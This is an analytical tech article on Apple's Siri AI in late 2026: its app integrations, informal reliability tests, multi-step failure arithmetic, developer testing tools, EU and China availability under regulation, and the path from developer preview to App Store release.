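Apple also plans a separate, larger change that would make Siri more like an agent. Gurman compares it to products such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, which Gizchina's *Apple Plans Agent Siri for 2027, China Waits* (2026) describes as tools that keep track of a person's goals, choose the next step and continue without a new prompt for each action. With the 27.3 betas, someone can ask Siri AI to archive old files as a one-time task. An agent of the kind Gurman describes might accept "keep my documents tidy" and still be working on it months later.

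Viticci is "very confident" that Apple is building such an agent for iOS 28, because the company could expand Siri AI so soon after launch only by giving it more tools. That is a reasonable inference about the software's design, but adding tools is easier than making an assistant dependable enough to work for weeks without supervision.

### How Apple's access compares with other developers'

In June, the MacSparky writer was most impressed by requests that crossed from one app to another, and wondered what would happen with third-party apps. The November preview gives those apps much, but not all, of what Apple's own apps have.

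| | Apple's apps | Other companies' apps |
|---|---|---|
| Siri AI can press buttons that have no declared action | No | No |
| The app can include skills | Yes | Yes |
| New abilities reach the public | Expected in December 2026 | Expected in spring 2027 |
| The app can reach files and settings across the device | In some cases, such as Finder | Only where the system or the person allows it |
| The app can run other apps' actions directly | Shortcuts can | No |

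The first row is perhaps the most surprising. Apple could have given Siri AI special control over its own software, but it didn't, according to *The New Siri AI*, an account of testing the version before 27.3. Siri AI could pretty reliably find and use the actions an app had declared, but it couldn't do anything else. The same limit applied to Apple's apps, the system settings and other companies' apps. Siri AI could look at the screen but not operate it. When no action was available, it often listed the steps for the person to follow by hand. The tester contrasts this with Claude and Codex on a Mac, which move the mouse and run terminal commands until they finish the job.

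Apple's reliance on declared actions helps other developers because it gives Apple a reason to improve the framework they all use. For example, a developer whose browser competes with Safari can now build actions for organizing tabs and clearing one site's history, and add a skill that explains them.

The rival still couldn't clear Safari's history, since iOS keeps each app's data separate. That restriction is much older than Siri AI and protects people from dishonest apps, but it means some requests will always be easier for Apple. Finder, for instance, can search nearly everything a person keeps on a Mac, while another company's file manager needs permission to see the same folders. Apple's control over running other apps' actions has a similar justification, but it also prevents anyone else from building a complete alternative to Siri or Shortcuts on top of App Intents.

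In Apple's examples, neither the person looking for a coffee shop nor the one archiving files names an app, which suggests another advantage for Apple's own apps. Other companies' tool intents are available only in certain contexts, and it isn't clear whether Apple's custom actions follow the same rules. If they don't, a person who says "archive my old files" will get Apple's file tools by default, and the maker of a better file manager will have to persuade people to ask for it by name.

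## How reliable Siri AI is, and how developers test it

The 27.3 betas give Siri AI many more actions to choose from, but nobody seems to have published a count of how often it gets them right. Nearly all the evidence on its accuracy and speed comes from journalists and bloggers who tried earlier versions on their own devices, either the September release or the summer betas before it.

### Four ways a request can fail

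Siri AI can choose the wrong app or tool, or fail to use the right one. In *Siri Successes and Failures*, the blogger podfeet (2026) describes asking it to send Telegram messages during long walks. This usually worked, but by late October Siri AI sometimes replied, "I'm sorry, but I can't send a Telegram." Since the same kind of request worked on other days, Siri AI probably had a way to send the message and didn't use it.

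Siri AI can also choose the right tool and give it the wrong input, for example by adding Maya to the Tigers with the number 21 instead of 12. In *testing Siri*, Brown (2026) asked the June beta to summarize a long document open in Pages, Apple's word processor. Siri AI analyzed only the first few lines or pages. People can easily miss this mistake, because a summary of a document's opening looks much like a summary of the whole document.

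Sometimes Siri AI understands the request but the action fails. Brown asked for a retro-futuristic picture of the Golden Gate Bridge and got one quickly, but Siri AI couldn't export it to Final Cut Pro, Apple's video editor, so Brown had to move it by hand.

The worst failure is a false report of success, because the user has no reason to check. None of these testers describes Siri AI claiming to have sent a message that it hadn't sent. In the nearest example, a tester of an early beta clicked to copy a link in Siri AI's window and saw the word "copied," but nothing had reached the clipboard. This was an ordinary button bug rather than a mistake by the model.

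A false report could easily start in a third-party app's own code. If Elite Hoops returned "Maya is now on the Tigers" before it finished saving her record, and the save then failed, Siri AI would have no way to detect the failure. It would tell the coach that Maya was on the team, and the coach might not find out otherwise until the game.

### Pogue's 125 tests and 24-hour log

David Pogue, a technology journalist, ran the largest informal test. He used the beta all summer, then gave the released version 125 requests. Some asked for a single fact, such as his driver's license number, and others were as open as "What are people waiting on me for?" Pogue's *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026) sums up the result as "so much better than you think." In Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026), Jason Snell agreed that Siri AI was "quite good" and mentioned "a few failures," especially in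 connecting to more apps, such as Health. Apple may already have fixed part of this, since Siri AI can answer questions about health data in the third public beta of iOS 27.3.

"A few" is too vague to give a success rate. Four failures in 125 would be a 97 percent success rate, and 12 would be 90 percent. That difference matters a lot for requests with many steps, though both rates sound good for single questions.

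Pogue's log of one day in late September, from dinner on Wednesday to dinner on Thursday, describes 14 requests. Siri AI gave him what he wanted on 12 of them. It found a flight's departure time while he was packing, a hotel loyalty number while people waited in line behind him, and the name of a barbecue restaurant from an earlier trip, which it worked out from his photos.

When Pogue asked for a photo of himself with Tim Cook, Apple's former chief executive, Siri AI replied that it couldn't find any. Pogue had never labeled Cook by name in his photo library. When he asked for photos of himself at Apple Park, the company's headquarters, Siri AI found them immediately. The photo he wanted was in his library, but Siri AI could find it only by location, not by Cook's name.

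Later, hungry and in a hurry, Pogue asked for the closest food of any kind. Siri AI sent him to a vending machine about 450 feet away, inside a locked federal building. The distance may well have been right, but Siri AI didn't account for the fact that he couldn't get in. A strict tester might count this as a success because the machine sells food, so the success rate depends partly on the tester.

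Only a few of the 14 requests changed or sent anything. Siri AI corrected a word in a message, split a restaurant bill and sent a photo to Pogue's wife. The rest were questions and searches. The log is therefore decent evidence that Siri AI can find things but weak evidence that it can operate apps, the main focus of the November preview.

### Slow answers to simple commands

Most complaints about the released version are about commands the old Siri already handled. In *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, Heer (2026) called the new Siri "really capable software now" but found that it took several seconds to pause audio, which Heer thought should be instant.

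Another user, davep (2026), reported much worse results in *Siri is broken* on 24 September. davep mainly uses Siri on an Apple Watch to set timers and reminders, which took around 20 seconds when it worked. More often, Siri either reported that the main device was unavailable, although the iPhone was in davep's pocket, or kept trying until it timed out. Siri was no better on the iPhone itself.

A month later, podfeet had a similar but milder problem with HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling lights, locks and other home devices. A spoken command used to start opening the garage door within a few seconds. With Siri AI, the command took 5 to 10 seconds to go out, and sometimes Siri AI didn't register it at all.

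Siri AI also failed to create some reminders. When podfeet asked for a reminder to look something up at home, Siri AI usually created it but sometimes said the iPhone had to be unlocked first. Each time, podfeet was wearing an unlocked Apple Watch, and podfeet could find no pattern in the failures.

It isn't certain why simple commands became slower. davep attributes the change to the watch no longer processing these requests itself. That would explain the delay and the errors about an unavailable device, but not the trouble on the iPhone. A language model may also take longer to interpret "pause" than the older software, which only had to recognize a short list of commands.

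People will more readily wait ten seconds for Siri AI to find an old donation in years of email than to pause a podcast, which they can do faster by pressing a button. Siri AI found such a donation for podfeet in a second or two. Tool intents may also be slow, because in the preview they always go through Apple's servers. If each step took, say, five seconds, a request with eight steps would take 40 seconds.

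### What these tests can't show

All of these people used the released version. In the press release announcing it, Apple wrote that Siri AI "already works seamlessly" with other companies' apps, such as when texting a friend in WhatsApp. Viticci wrote more cautiously in a review that results "aren't always perfect." Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Ships (But Still Beta)*, quotes both. podfeet's trouble with Telegram, another messaging app, suggests that Viticci was closer to the truth.

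Tests of the summer betas were similarly positive overall. Cult of Mac repeated Apple's three biggest keynote demonstrations with the tester's own data, and nearly everything worked as well as it had for Apple. Techlicious' *Is the new Siri really better* compared the old and new versions for a couple of weeks in July. Siri AI was clearly better at follow-up requests, such as turning on one alarm and then the others set for around the same time, but "a couple of the headline tricks" didn't work well.

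It is hard to estimate Siri AI's success rate from these reports. Pogue says he picked a hectic day to show what Siri AI could do, and Cult of Mac tested tasks that Apple had chosen to demonstrate. People who post about broken timers aren't a random sample of users either. Even if Pogue's day had been typical, 12 successes in 14 requests would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60 to 96 percent.

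Most testers also tried each request only once. A language model can respond differently to the same words, as happened with podfeet's reminders. If a command fails one time in ten, someone who tries it once will probably conclude that it works.

A fairer method is to use the same requests on every version. Nick Heer did this in June in *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive*, with requests first tried on Siri in 2018. The old Siri always had trouble with a request for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office," and the first beta of Siri AI handled it flawlessly. That is good evidence of improvement on this request. To estimate how reliable Siri AI is in general, somebody would need to do the same with hundreds of requests, repeat each one several times, and check what actually happened in the apps.

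The software also keeps changing. podfeet and a friend found that opening an old conversation in the Siri app sometimes opened windows in unrelated apps. podfeet reported the problem to Apple, and it was gone in macOS 27.2. A test from September may therefore understate how reliable the version people use in December is, and a week of problems with the 27.3 betas would be weak evidence about the version App Store customers get in spring.

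When Apple delayed the personal Siri in March 2025, its Siri chief reportedly told staff that the features worked properly only two-thirds to 80 percent of the time. Willison called failures at that rate "unacceptable for a consumer product like this." Apple has published no comparable figure for Siri AI.

### Why long chains are harder

Each added step makes a request more likely to fail, which is also why 15 separate calls are riskier than one batch action. If eight independent steps each succeed 95 percent of the time, all eight will succeed about 66 percent of the time (0.95^8).

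| Success per step | 8 steps | 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 66 percent | 19 percent |
| 99 percent | 92 percent | 72 percent |

The figures are illustrative, not measurements of Siri AI. The last column assumes 32 tool calls, the most Siri AI can make within a skill.

An assistant that is right 95 percent of the time would feel dependable to someone who mostly sets alarms and asks questions, but on eight-step tasks it would succeed about as often as the Siri features that Apple held back in 2025. Good results on single requests, such as most of Pogue's, are therefore weak evidence of how well Siri AI handles requests with many steps.

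The steps in a real request aren't independent, which can raise or lower the chance that the whole request succeeds. If the phone loses its connection, every remaining step fails. If Siri AI picks the wrong Tigers at the start, it may carry out every later step correctly but for the wrong team. On the other hand, mistakes tend to cluster in difficult requests, which can raise the overall success rate. Suppose half of all eight-step requests have steps that succeed 99 percent of the time, and the other half have steps that succeed 91 percent of the time. The average step succeeds 95 percent of the time, but about 70 percent of requests succeed, compared with 66 percent if every step had the same 95 percent chance.

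A long task that fails can also leave work half finished. If Siri AI stops after moving 200 of 500 old files, the user has to work out which ones it moved.

### Checking results and asking the person

The calculation assumes that nobody notices a mistake until the end. Siri AI can do better than the calculation predicts if it or the app checks each step before starting the next.

Suppose a check catches 90 percent of failed steps and Siri AI tries those steps once more, with the same 95 percent chance of success. Each step then succeeds a little over 99 percent of the time. An eight-step task succeeds 94 percent of the time instead of 66, and a 32-step task succeeds 79 percent instead of 19.

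For this to work, the check has to use something other than the model's own account of what it did. After adding Maya, for instance, Elite Hoops could read her record back from its database and return her team, position and number for Siri AI to compare with the request. A second attempt also needs a real chance of producing a different result. Retrying may help if a server was briefly busy, but if a tool's description is misleading, the model will probably choose the same wrong tool again. And if the first attempt succeeded but reported an error, retrying could place the same order twice.

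Asking the person helps most when one step is much less certain than the others. In a request with eight steps, for example, seven might each succeed 99 percent of the time, while one, choosing between two teams called the Tigers, succeeds only 70 percent of the time. The whole request then succeeds about 65 percent of the time. If Siri AI asks which team the coach means, and this raises that step to 99 percent, the whole request succeeds about 92 percent of the time. A question at any other step would have made almost no difference.

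Pogue's log has a simple example of Siri AI asking before it makes a change. After telling him the dates of his son's Family Weekend, Siri AI offered to add them to his calendar, so he could catch a wrong date before it was saved. But each question takes time, and a person who has to supervise all eight steps might as well do the task by hand.

### Testing the app's own code

Developers can't fix Siri AI's model, but they can find out whether a failure comes from their app. Apple introduced the App Intents Testing framework for this purpose in June. At the November question session that Gubarenko recorded, Apple's engineers recommended using it first, to check everything that should behave the same way every time.

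In a test, the developer names an app intent, supplies its inputs, runs it and compares the result with the expected one. For example, the developer of Elite Hoops could add Maya to a test team as number 12 and check that her record is correct. In a second test, the developer could try to add another player with the same number and check that the app doesn't allow it.

These tests run the app intent from outside the app, the same way Siri and Shortcuts do, according to Apple's *App Intents Testing*. Sriram (2026) points out in *Validate your App Intents adoption with AppIntentsTesting* that they also don't need to tap through the app's screens. Tests that tap through screens often break when a designer moves a button.

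Besides testing actions, the framework lets a developer check that a search for "Tigers" returns the right team, that the team is in Spotlight's index, and that the app has correctly marked what is on the screen. Without these checks, a developer could spend days rewriting a tool's description when the problem was that the app had never indexed its teams.

In June, Ravi asked in *Sirikit to AppIntent Migration*, a thread on Apple's forum, how to confirm that Siri AI can find an app intent and reach it through natural language. An Apple engineer recommended App Intents Testing and said that if the tests pass, the system can reach the intent. But the tests specify which action to run and with which inputs, so they can't show whether Siri AI would have chosen that action from a coach's words.

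### Testing Siri AI's choices

Developers use Siri Evaluations to check which tools and skills Siri AI chooses, and in what order, in scenarios they write. One scenario for Elite Hoops might be the ambiguous request "take Maya out for Saturday," which should lead to the lineup tool. If Siri AI chooses wrongly, the developer can rewrite the descriptions or combine two similar tools, then run the scenario again. The engineers told developers to expect several rounds of this.

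Siri Evaluations can probably also check inputs. Apple's documentation of App Intents Testing includes ways to specify which app intent should run and with which inputs, and to identify one of an app's skills. These are probably for testing Siri AI, since a developer would have little need to specify which intent should run if the test itself had chosen it.

Because the model's choices can vary, passing a test once is weak evidence that a scenario works reliably. If Siri AI chooses the wrong tool 5 percent of the time, a developer who runs the scenario 20 times has only a 64 percent chance of seeing the mistake. A 95 percent chance takes 59 runs. The number of runs Apple allows therefore matters, but when someone asked whether usage limits would apply to the developer or the user, the engineers had no definite answer. They also gave no advice on how often to retest. Developers should probably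 retest after every system update, because Apple could change the model without any change to the app.

Apple has another tool with a confusingly similar name. Apple (2026) describes the Evaluations framework, which can compare a model's tool calls with an expected sequence. It is for AI features that developers build into their own apps and can use a second language model to grade answers. Siri Evaluations doesn't use a model as a judge. The reasoning behind both is similar, though. As Rhyne and Chuengsatiansup (2026), in *Meet the Evaluations framework*, put it, "in a probabilistic world, unit tests alone won't suffice." (A unit test checks that one piece of code gives the expected result.)

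The two layers of testing for Siri AI catch different failures:

| Failure | App Intents Testing | Siri Evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong app or tool | Misses it, because the test chooses the action | Can catch it, for the wordings the developer tries |
| Wrong input | Shows only whether the app rejects an impossible one | Can probably catch it |
| Failed action | Can catch it, under the conditions of the test | Isn't designed for it |
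| False report of success | Can catch one that starts in the app, if the test also checks the stored record | Doesn't grade what Siri AI finally tells the person |

Scenarios also come from someone who knows the app well. The developer of Elite Hoops will think of "add a player," but a parent helping out for one evening might say "put my daughter down for the blue team." Developers can collect such wordings by watching first-time users, and turn each one that fails into a new scenario.

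An action can pass every test and still fail on someone's phone because the connection is poor, two teams have the same name or another app offers a similar tool. Developers will have to try their most important requests by hand on real devices, then open the app to check whether Siri AI reported the result correctly.

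## Which countries, languages, devices and users are covered

Whether developers and users can try Siri AI with an app depends on their device, its language, their age and where they live. Apple doesn't offer Siri AI on iPhones in the European Union, for example, so some developers can't test their apps with it on an iPhone. Apple opened the preview to "any developer," which is accurate in that any kind of app can now take part, but Tsai put "All" in quotation marks in the title of the post that collected developers' reactions.

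### Devices and ages

Siri AI needs a device that supports Apple Intelligence. BGR's *Every Apple Device Compatible With Siri AI* and a list from the gadget site NoypiGeeks, both from before the public release, give these models:

| Product | Models that can run Siri AI |
|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and every model from the iPhone 16 on |
| iPad | iPad mini with the A17 Pro chip, and iPads with an M1 chip or newer |
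| Mac | Macs with an M1 chip or newer, and the MacBook Neo |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or newer, Ultra 2 or newer, and SE 3, if paired with an iPhone that has Siri AI |
| Headset | Vision Pro |

Many iPhones that run iOS 27 are missing from the table. According to TechCabal's *All Apple Intelligence features you should expect in iOS 27*, everything from the iPhone 11 to the standard iPhone 15 gets the update without Siri AI. The iPhone 15 was Apple's newest standard model until September 2024, so many people with fairly recent phones can't use a tool intent. A developer who wants to offer them voice commands has to keep the older App Shortcuts, which use set phrases.

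TechCabal also lists a few extras that only the most powerful phones get, such as more expressive voices and better dictation. These probably have little effect on how well Siri AI operates apps, since calls to tool intents go through Apple's servers whichever phone the person has.

Siri AI is also unavailable to anyone under 13, according to Quintet's *Apple Just Opened Siri AI to Every App, Here's What Changes* (2026). The age limit hardly affects a basketball coach who uses Elite Hoops, but a 12-year-old on the team couldn't ask Siri AI to find tonight's plays. The November preview is also of almost no use to the developer of a reading app for young children.

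### Languages

The device must be set to a language that Siri AI supports. Support began with English in the public release of iOS 27 on 14 September. Apple planned to add five more languages in October, according to Engadget's *Siri AI will be available in French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish*. It added French with iOS 27.2 late that month, shortly before the first 27.3 betas.

The list is much shorter than the one for Apple Intelligence as a whole, which Apple (2026) gave in June as 16 languages. When the preview opened in November, they divided like this:

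| Status for Siri AI | Languages |
|---|---|
| Available | English, French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish |
| "Coming soon" | Norwegian, Traditional Chinese, Turkish, Vietnamese |
| On neither list | Danish, Dutch, German, Italian, Simplified Chinese, Swedish |

Apple could add some of the second group when it releases iOS 27.3, or later. Five of the six languages in the third group are official languages of the EU, and people in mainland China write in the sixth. Apple can't currently offer Siri AI on the iPhone in the EU or mainland China. French, Portuguese and Spanish are EU languages too, but most of their speakers live outside the EU. Apple seems to have started with the languages that would reach the most iPhone users, although it hasn't explained the order.

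### What people and developers in the EU can use

In the EU, Siri AI works on the Mac and Vision Pro but not on the iPhone, iPad or Apple Watch. The Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU law at the center of the dispute, places special duties on "gatekeepers," companies that run platforms other businesses depend on. It applies only to platforms that the European Commission, the EU's executive body, has designated. 9to5Mac's *The new Siri won't be available on iPhones in the EU* (2026) explains that the Mac and Vision Pro aren't subject to the same requirements as the iPhone. Siri AI isn't available on the Apple Watch because it needs a paired iPhone to work there.

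This means a German can use Siri AI on a Mac, but only after setting it to a supported language such as English.

Apple announced the restriction on 8 June in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU* (2026), which adds that developers in the EU can't test or use the new features for their apps on iOS 27, iPadOS 27 or watchOS 27. Radar Digital's *Apple releases Siri AI for third-party apps on iOS 27.3* (2026) confirmed in November that Siri AI was still unavailable there on all three systems.

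If the developer of Elite Hoops lived in Lisbon, they could still write tool intents and skills. They should also be able to try them on a Mac with macOS 27.3, if the app runs there. App Intents Testing should still work on an iPhone, because it doesn't need Siri AI. But someone outside the EU would have to test whether Siri AI picks the right tool on a coach's iPhone, and what it does when the phone is locked.

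The developer might accept this trouble to reach customers in the United States or Brazil, but no customers at home could use the result on a phone. This makes Rui Carmo's annoyance at the November announcement easy to understand.

Simon Støvring, another developer in the EU, was considering apps that could use Apple's language models, but said in June that it was hard to tell which ideas Siri AI already covered because it wasn't available to try. *No Siri AI in EU* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Støvring's complaint that "unlike Apple, I intend to build software for the entire world."

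### What the Digital Markets Act requires

The relevant rule is Article 6(7) of the DMA. The European Commission's *EU Citizens Q&A* explains that a gatekeeper must give other companies free access to the same hardware and software features of its operating system that its own products use. The aim is to let outside products compete on equal terms. Earlier decisions on Article 6(7), for example, require Apple to let other makers' smartwatches receive iPhone notifications with pictures and reply to them.

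According to the same Q&A, the DMA covers AI built into a platform the Commission has already designated. Since Siri AI can read a person's messages, look at the screen and carry out actions in apps, a rival assistant on the iPhone would need equivalent access. *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) describes this requirement as a real obligation and the starting point of Apple's argument, whatever one thinks of the rest of that argument.

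The November preview probably expands Apple's obligation. If Apple launched Siri AI on European iPhones, the Commission could well expect Apple to give rival assistants access to developers' custom actions too.

A company that breaks the DMA risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, or 20 percent if it does so repeatedly.

### Apple's proposal and the Commission's answer

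Apple says regulators have an "extreme interpretation" of the DMA that would require it to let any virtual assistant read private data and control other apps from the day Siri AI launched in the EU, without the protections that keep people safe. An assistant with that access could send messages and make purchases without the user's ongoing supervision, and an attacker might hijack it.

As an alternative, Apple proposed a "Trusted System Agent," software that would sit between a person's data and a rival assistant. Apple has published few details. Tsai quotes the developer Kyle Howells, who gives a rough example of the kind of request at issue: "Find the place my friend said we should go swimming and give me directions."

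A rival assistant with direct access could search the person's messages, read the conversation and work out which place the friend meant. If it had to go through an intermediary, it might instead have Apple's software find the place and return only the answer, and the rest of the conversation would never reach the rival's servers. Howells objects that Apple's software would then do the difficult part of the request, so the rival couldn't benefit from having a better model.

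Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU and then introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. The Commission refused. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that Apple had simply asked for an 18-month exemption, during which no other AI agent would have had an equal chance with iPhone users. He compared this to asking a police officer for an exemption from the speed limit (Chan 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He also said that keeping Siri AI out of the EU was Apple's decision alone, because nothing in the DMA prohibits new products.

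Despite their conflicting statements, both sides agree that Apple offered a way to open its system and wanted to launch Siri AI before that was ready. Calling such a launch an exemption seems fair, since Siri AI would have had access that its competitors lacked. But Regnier's point that the decision was Apple's alone leaves out the fines Apple could have faced for launching.

Apple and the European Commission disagree more sharply about how serious Apple's proposal was. According to the Financial Times, as quoted by longtime Apple blogger Gruber (2026), Apple first put the idea to the Commission in November 2025 but hadn't built it and wanted assurances before starting. A Commission official told the newspaper that Apple had offered no concrete details beyond the general concept, but Apple told journalists that the proposal was quite detailed.

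Gruber finds Apple more credible because it spoke on the record and the official was anonymous. This adds only a little weight to Apple's account, since Apple hasn't published the proposal and outsiders can't check it.

### Should Apple get an answer before it builds?

Gruber says Apple sent a team, including engineers, to Brussels to ask whether the intermediary would comply with the DMA. In his summary, the Commission replied that Apple should build it first, and the Commission would then decide after hearing from competitors. Apple didn't want to spend up to two years on software for one market and only then learn whether it was acceptable.

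Developers found this complaint ironic because, as Tsai and Wojtek Pietrusiewicz pointed out, Apple treats them the same way. To find out whether the App Store would accept an app idea, a developer has to build the app and submit it. Tsai has some sympathy for Apple, because building something that a regulator may reject is risky. But Apple can bear that risk far more easily than a small developer can, and it can keep selling iPhones in the EU without the feature.

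Apple also weakened its own case when Greg Joswiak, its marketing chief, said in a June interview that none of its engineers were working on a solution at the time. Apple had promised in its statement to "continue working" to bring Siri AI to the EU. Both could be true if Apple meant that it would keep talking to regulators, but a company waiting for a political solution would do much the same.

### The argument about security

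The EchoLeak attack on Microsoft's Copilot showed that Apple is right to worry about hijacked assistants. An assistant with weaker safeguards than Siri AI's could do serious damage on a phone with messages, photos and payment apps.

But attackers could hijack Siri AI too, so the risk alone doesn't explain why only Apple's assistant should have this access. Developer Amy Worrall suggests that people who find the EU's position confusing miss its starting point, which is that under the DMA, a gatekeeper can't assume it is more trustworthy than other companies. If Apple's AI can read someone's data, they should be able to let another company's AI read it too.

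Tsai adds that people already give other apps such access. Someone can give a mail app with AI features the password to their mail account, which lets the app read and change everything on the server. Letting an assistant search the messages stored on the phone could expose less. Tsai concludes that Apple's real aim is to make it difficult to compete with Siri.

That may be too harsh. A mail app can reach only mail, while an assistant that can combine mail with payments and messages gives an attacker more ways to cause harm. But that is a reason to require confirmations and security reviews for every assistant, including Apple's, and not a very good reason for an 18-month head start.

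### The July decision on Google's Android

The Commission has so far ruled on Google's assistant but not Apple's. Google had built Gemini into Android in the EU, so the Commission could examine a product already in use. In July 2026 it ordered Google to give other AI services the same access to Android features that Gemini has, according to a report that Tsai (2026) quotes.

This was a specification decision, in which the European Commission sets out how a company should meet its obligations. It is not a finding that the company has broken the law, and it carries no fine, according to the Commission's interoperability page.

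The details of the Commission's order to Google may matter for Siri AI because the order applies Article 6(7), which also applies to Apple. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026), a legal analysis, compares the order with the April draft. The Commission kept 12 of the draft's 13 features but classed five of them as restricted. Google may require an assistant to pass Google's own certification process before using those five. The analysis describes this as giving back to Google discretion that the April draft had denied it.

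Apple had objected to that draft, although the case concerned a competitor. In its legal response, Apple argued, among other things, that the Commission was extending access beyond how a gatekeeper itself uses its own features.

So Apple made its June statement when the draft was the best guide to what the Commission wanted. The final decision lets a gatekeeper check who gets the most sensitive features, which weakens the claim that the DMA would force Apple to open everything without protections. The decision could also be a model for a compromise on the iPhone. Gruber doubted this in August, and couldn't imagine Apple accepting some of the other requirements, such as letting rival assistants run in the background without restrictions.

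### Talks since June

Siri AI still isn't available on European iPhones, although the tone of the dispute has softened since June. Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, spoke by video with Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, on 30 June, according to *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold 'constructive' talks* (Stanciuc, 2026). The talks had stalled by 5 October, according to *Apple-KI* (2026), an article in the Austrian newspaper Heute.

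Eight days later, Apple announced new products and added a sentence to its EU small print about working "constructively" with the EU to find a way forward. Schwuchow (2026), in *Apple äußert sich zu Siri AI in der EU*, took some hope from this because Apple had accused regulators in June of refusing to engage constructively. The new products included HomeView, a tablet with a speaker, which Apple isn't selling in the EU.

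mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* (2026), published on 2 November, is the most hopeful report. It reports that the journalist Malte Kirchner heard on the sidelines of an Apple event that the outlook was better than the small print suggested. The article's guess, based on this secondhand information, is that Siri AI will reach the EU, including in German, with iOS 27.5 in spring 2027. Neither Apple nor the Commission has given such a date.

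mobiFlip also suspects that the DMA was a pretext, because Siri AI was unfinished and lacked many languages. The missing languages could explain a delay in Germany or Italy. They can't explain one in Ireland, where Apple could have launched in English in September, or in France, Spain and Portugal since October.

On 8 December, John Ternus, Cook's successor, said in Berlin that Apple wanted to make the new Siri available to everyone. Rhein-Zeitung's *Apple-Chef* (2026) reports that he also made clear that Apple would stick to its principles. Apple's position is therefore much the same as it was in June, though its tone is friendlier.

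How long the delay lasts depends partly on how much it costs Apple. In July, the economist Scott Morton (2026) wrote in *Artificial-intelligence competition in Europe* that Apple probably wouldn't want to wait too long before selling iPhones with the new Siri to Europeans. Gruber had argued in June that the absence of Siri AI mostly hurts iPhone users, who have little reason to switch to Android because its AI features face the same law. Five months after Scott Morton's paper, Gruber's view fits events better. But the cost to Apple should grow as more apps elsewhere support Siri AI and Apple sells more products that depend on it.

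### Mainland China

Siri AI wasn't available on iPhones and iPads in China at launch either. TechRound, a British technology site, says the regulatory reasons differed from those in the EU. In November, Gizchina described China as still waiting for the feature, and Simplified Chinese isn't among the languages Apple lists as coming soon.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI require services offered to the public to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms if the services could influence public opinion. Regulators apply that category broadly. Foreign companies have usually looked for a Chinese partner whose models are already approved. In February 2025, Alibaba's chairman said Apple had chosen Alibaba's AI for iPhones sold in China. It is unclear whether that arrangement covers Siri AI, which Apple announced 16 months later.

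In mainland China, a local partner might have to replace a large part of the system, because Apple's most capable model runs in Google's data centers and Google doesn't offer Gemini there. If Apple used another company's model as the planner, that model might choose different tools for the same request. Developers with Chinese customers would then have to test their tool intents and skills again, even if their app's code stayed the same.

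## From developer preview to the App Store

A coach in the United States with a new iPhone set to English meets all of Siri AI's requirements, but still can't use it to add Maya to the Tigers in Elite Hoops. Even if Jordan Morgan finished the app's tool intent tomorrow, only a small group of testers could use it before spring 2027.

### Who can use an integration at each stage

An iPhone app usually goes through four stages before it reaches customers. Two of them use TestFlight, Apple's service for giving people test versions of apps.

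| Stage | Who can normally use the app | Open to the new integrations? |
|---|---|---|
| Development build | The developer, and people whose devices the developer has registered | Yes |
| Internal TestFlight testing | Up to 100 members of the developer's own team | Yes |
| External TestFlight testing | Up to 10,000 people the developer invites | Apparently not |
| App Store release | Anyone with a suitable device | No |

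AI Strides' *Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to Developers* (2026) confirms that internal testers can start now but App Store customers can't. Levytam also mentions only internal testing, so external testing is probably still closed.

Testers also need the 27.3 beta and a device that supports Siri AI. According to Gubarenko, Apple's engineers said in November that tools and skills have no extra restrictions on older supported models such as the iPhone 15 Pro.

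Restricting testing to internal testers matters most to small developers. A company with 50 employees can ask all of them to try its app, but a developer who works alone has to add friends to the team and give them some access to the developer account. The restriction also makes it harder to find out how customers would phrase their requests, because people on the team already know the terms used in the app.

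Apple reviews the first version of an app before external testers receive it. Apple may be keeping that stage closed because it hasn't yet decided how to review tool intents and skills.

### December for iOS 27.3, spring for apps

Apple expects the first integrations with other companies' apps to reach customers "within a few months," according to EconoTimes' *Apple Opens Siri AI Preview for App Actions Across Four Systems* (2026), and will accept App Store submissions from spring 2027. Spring begins four and a half months after the November announcement, so "a few months" is slightly optimistic. Because spring lasts until late June, a developer who plans for March could have to wait until then.

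In early November, Voorhees guessed that iOS 27.3 would come out in January "if history is any indicator," and iOS 16.3, 17.3 and 18.3 all came out that month. But Apple is ahead of its usual schedule this year. It released iOS 27.2 in late October, whereas iOS 18.2 and 26.2 both came out in December. On 1 December, AppleInsider expected the final version of iOS 27.3 later that month.

The software's build number also points to December. *Apple Releases Second Public Betas of iOS 27.3, macOS 27.3, and More* (Levytam, 2026) lists a revised iPhone and iPad beta as build 24C5049f. Build numbers for iOS 18.2 and 26.2 began with 22C and 23C, so iOS 27.3 seems to have taken the second update's usual place in Apple's schedule.

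iOS 27.3 can arrive months before any third-party app uses the new tools. The update includes a planner that can read skills and call tool intents, but the tools and skills are in the apps, and they reach customers only when a developer submits a new version and Apple approves it. Someone who installs iOS 27.3 in December could ask Siri AI to organize Safari's tabs that day, but would probably have to wait until at least March to use it with Elite Hoops.

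This gap is longer than usual. Apple doesn't accept App Store apps built with a beta of Xcode, but it normally starts accepting apps with new features at about the time it releases the matching system update. Apple has therefore chosen to add a delay by waiting until spring. This gives it more time to write rules and see how its servers handle the load, and gives customers time to install the update.

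According to Voorhees, developers will be able to customize snippets, the small views of an app's information that appear in Siri, as soon as iOS 27.3 comes out, rather than having to wait until spring. Some apps may also benefit without an update, because Siri AI can now find any entity in Spotlight's semantic index and some apps already put their content there. It's unclear whether Siri AI will find that content in December or only after the developer submits a new version in spring.

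### What the later betas changed

Apple released the second developer betas on 16 November. *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) reports that these betas gave Siri AI access to health data and to the full web page open in Safari. Access to the full page matters because the answer to a question is often below the part shown on screen.

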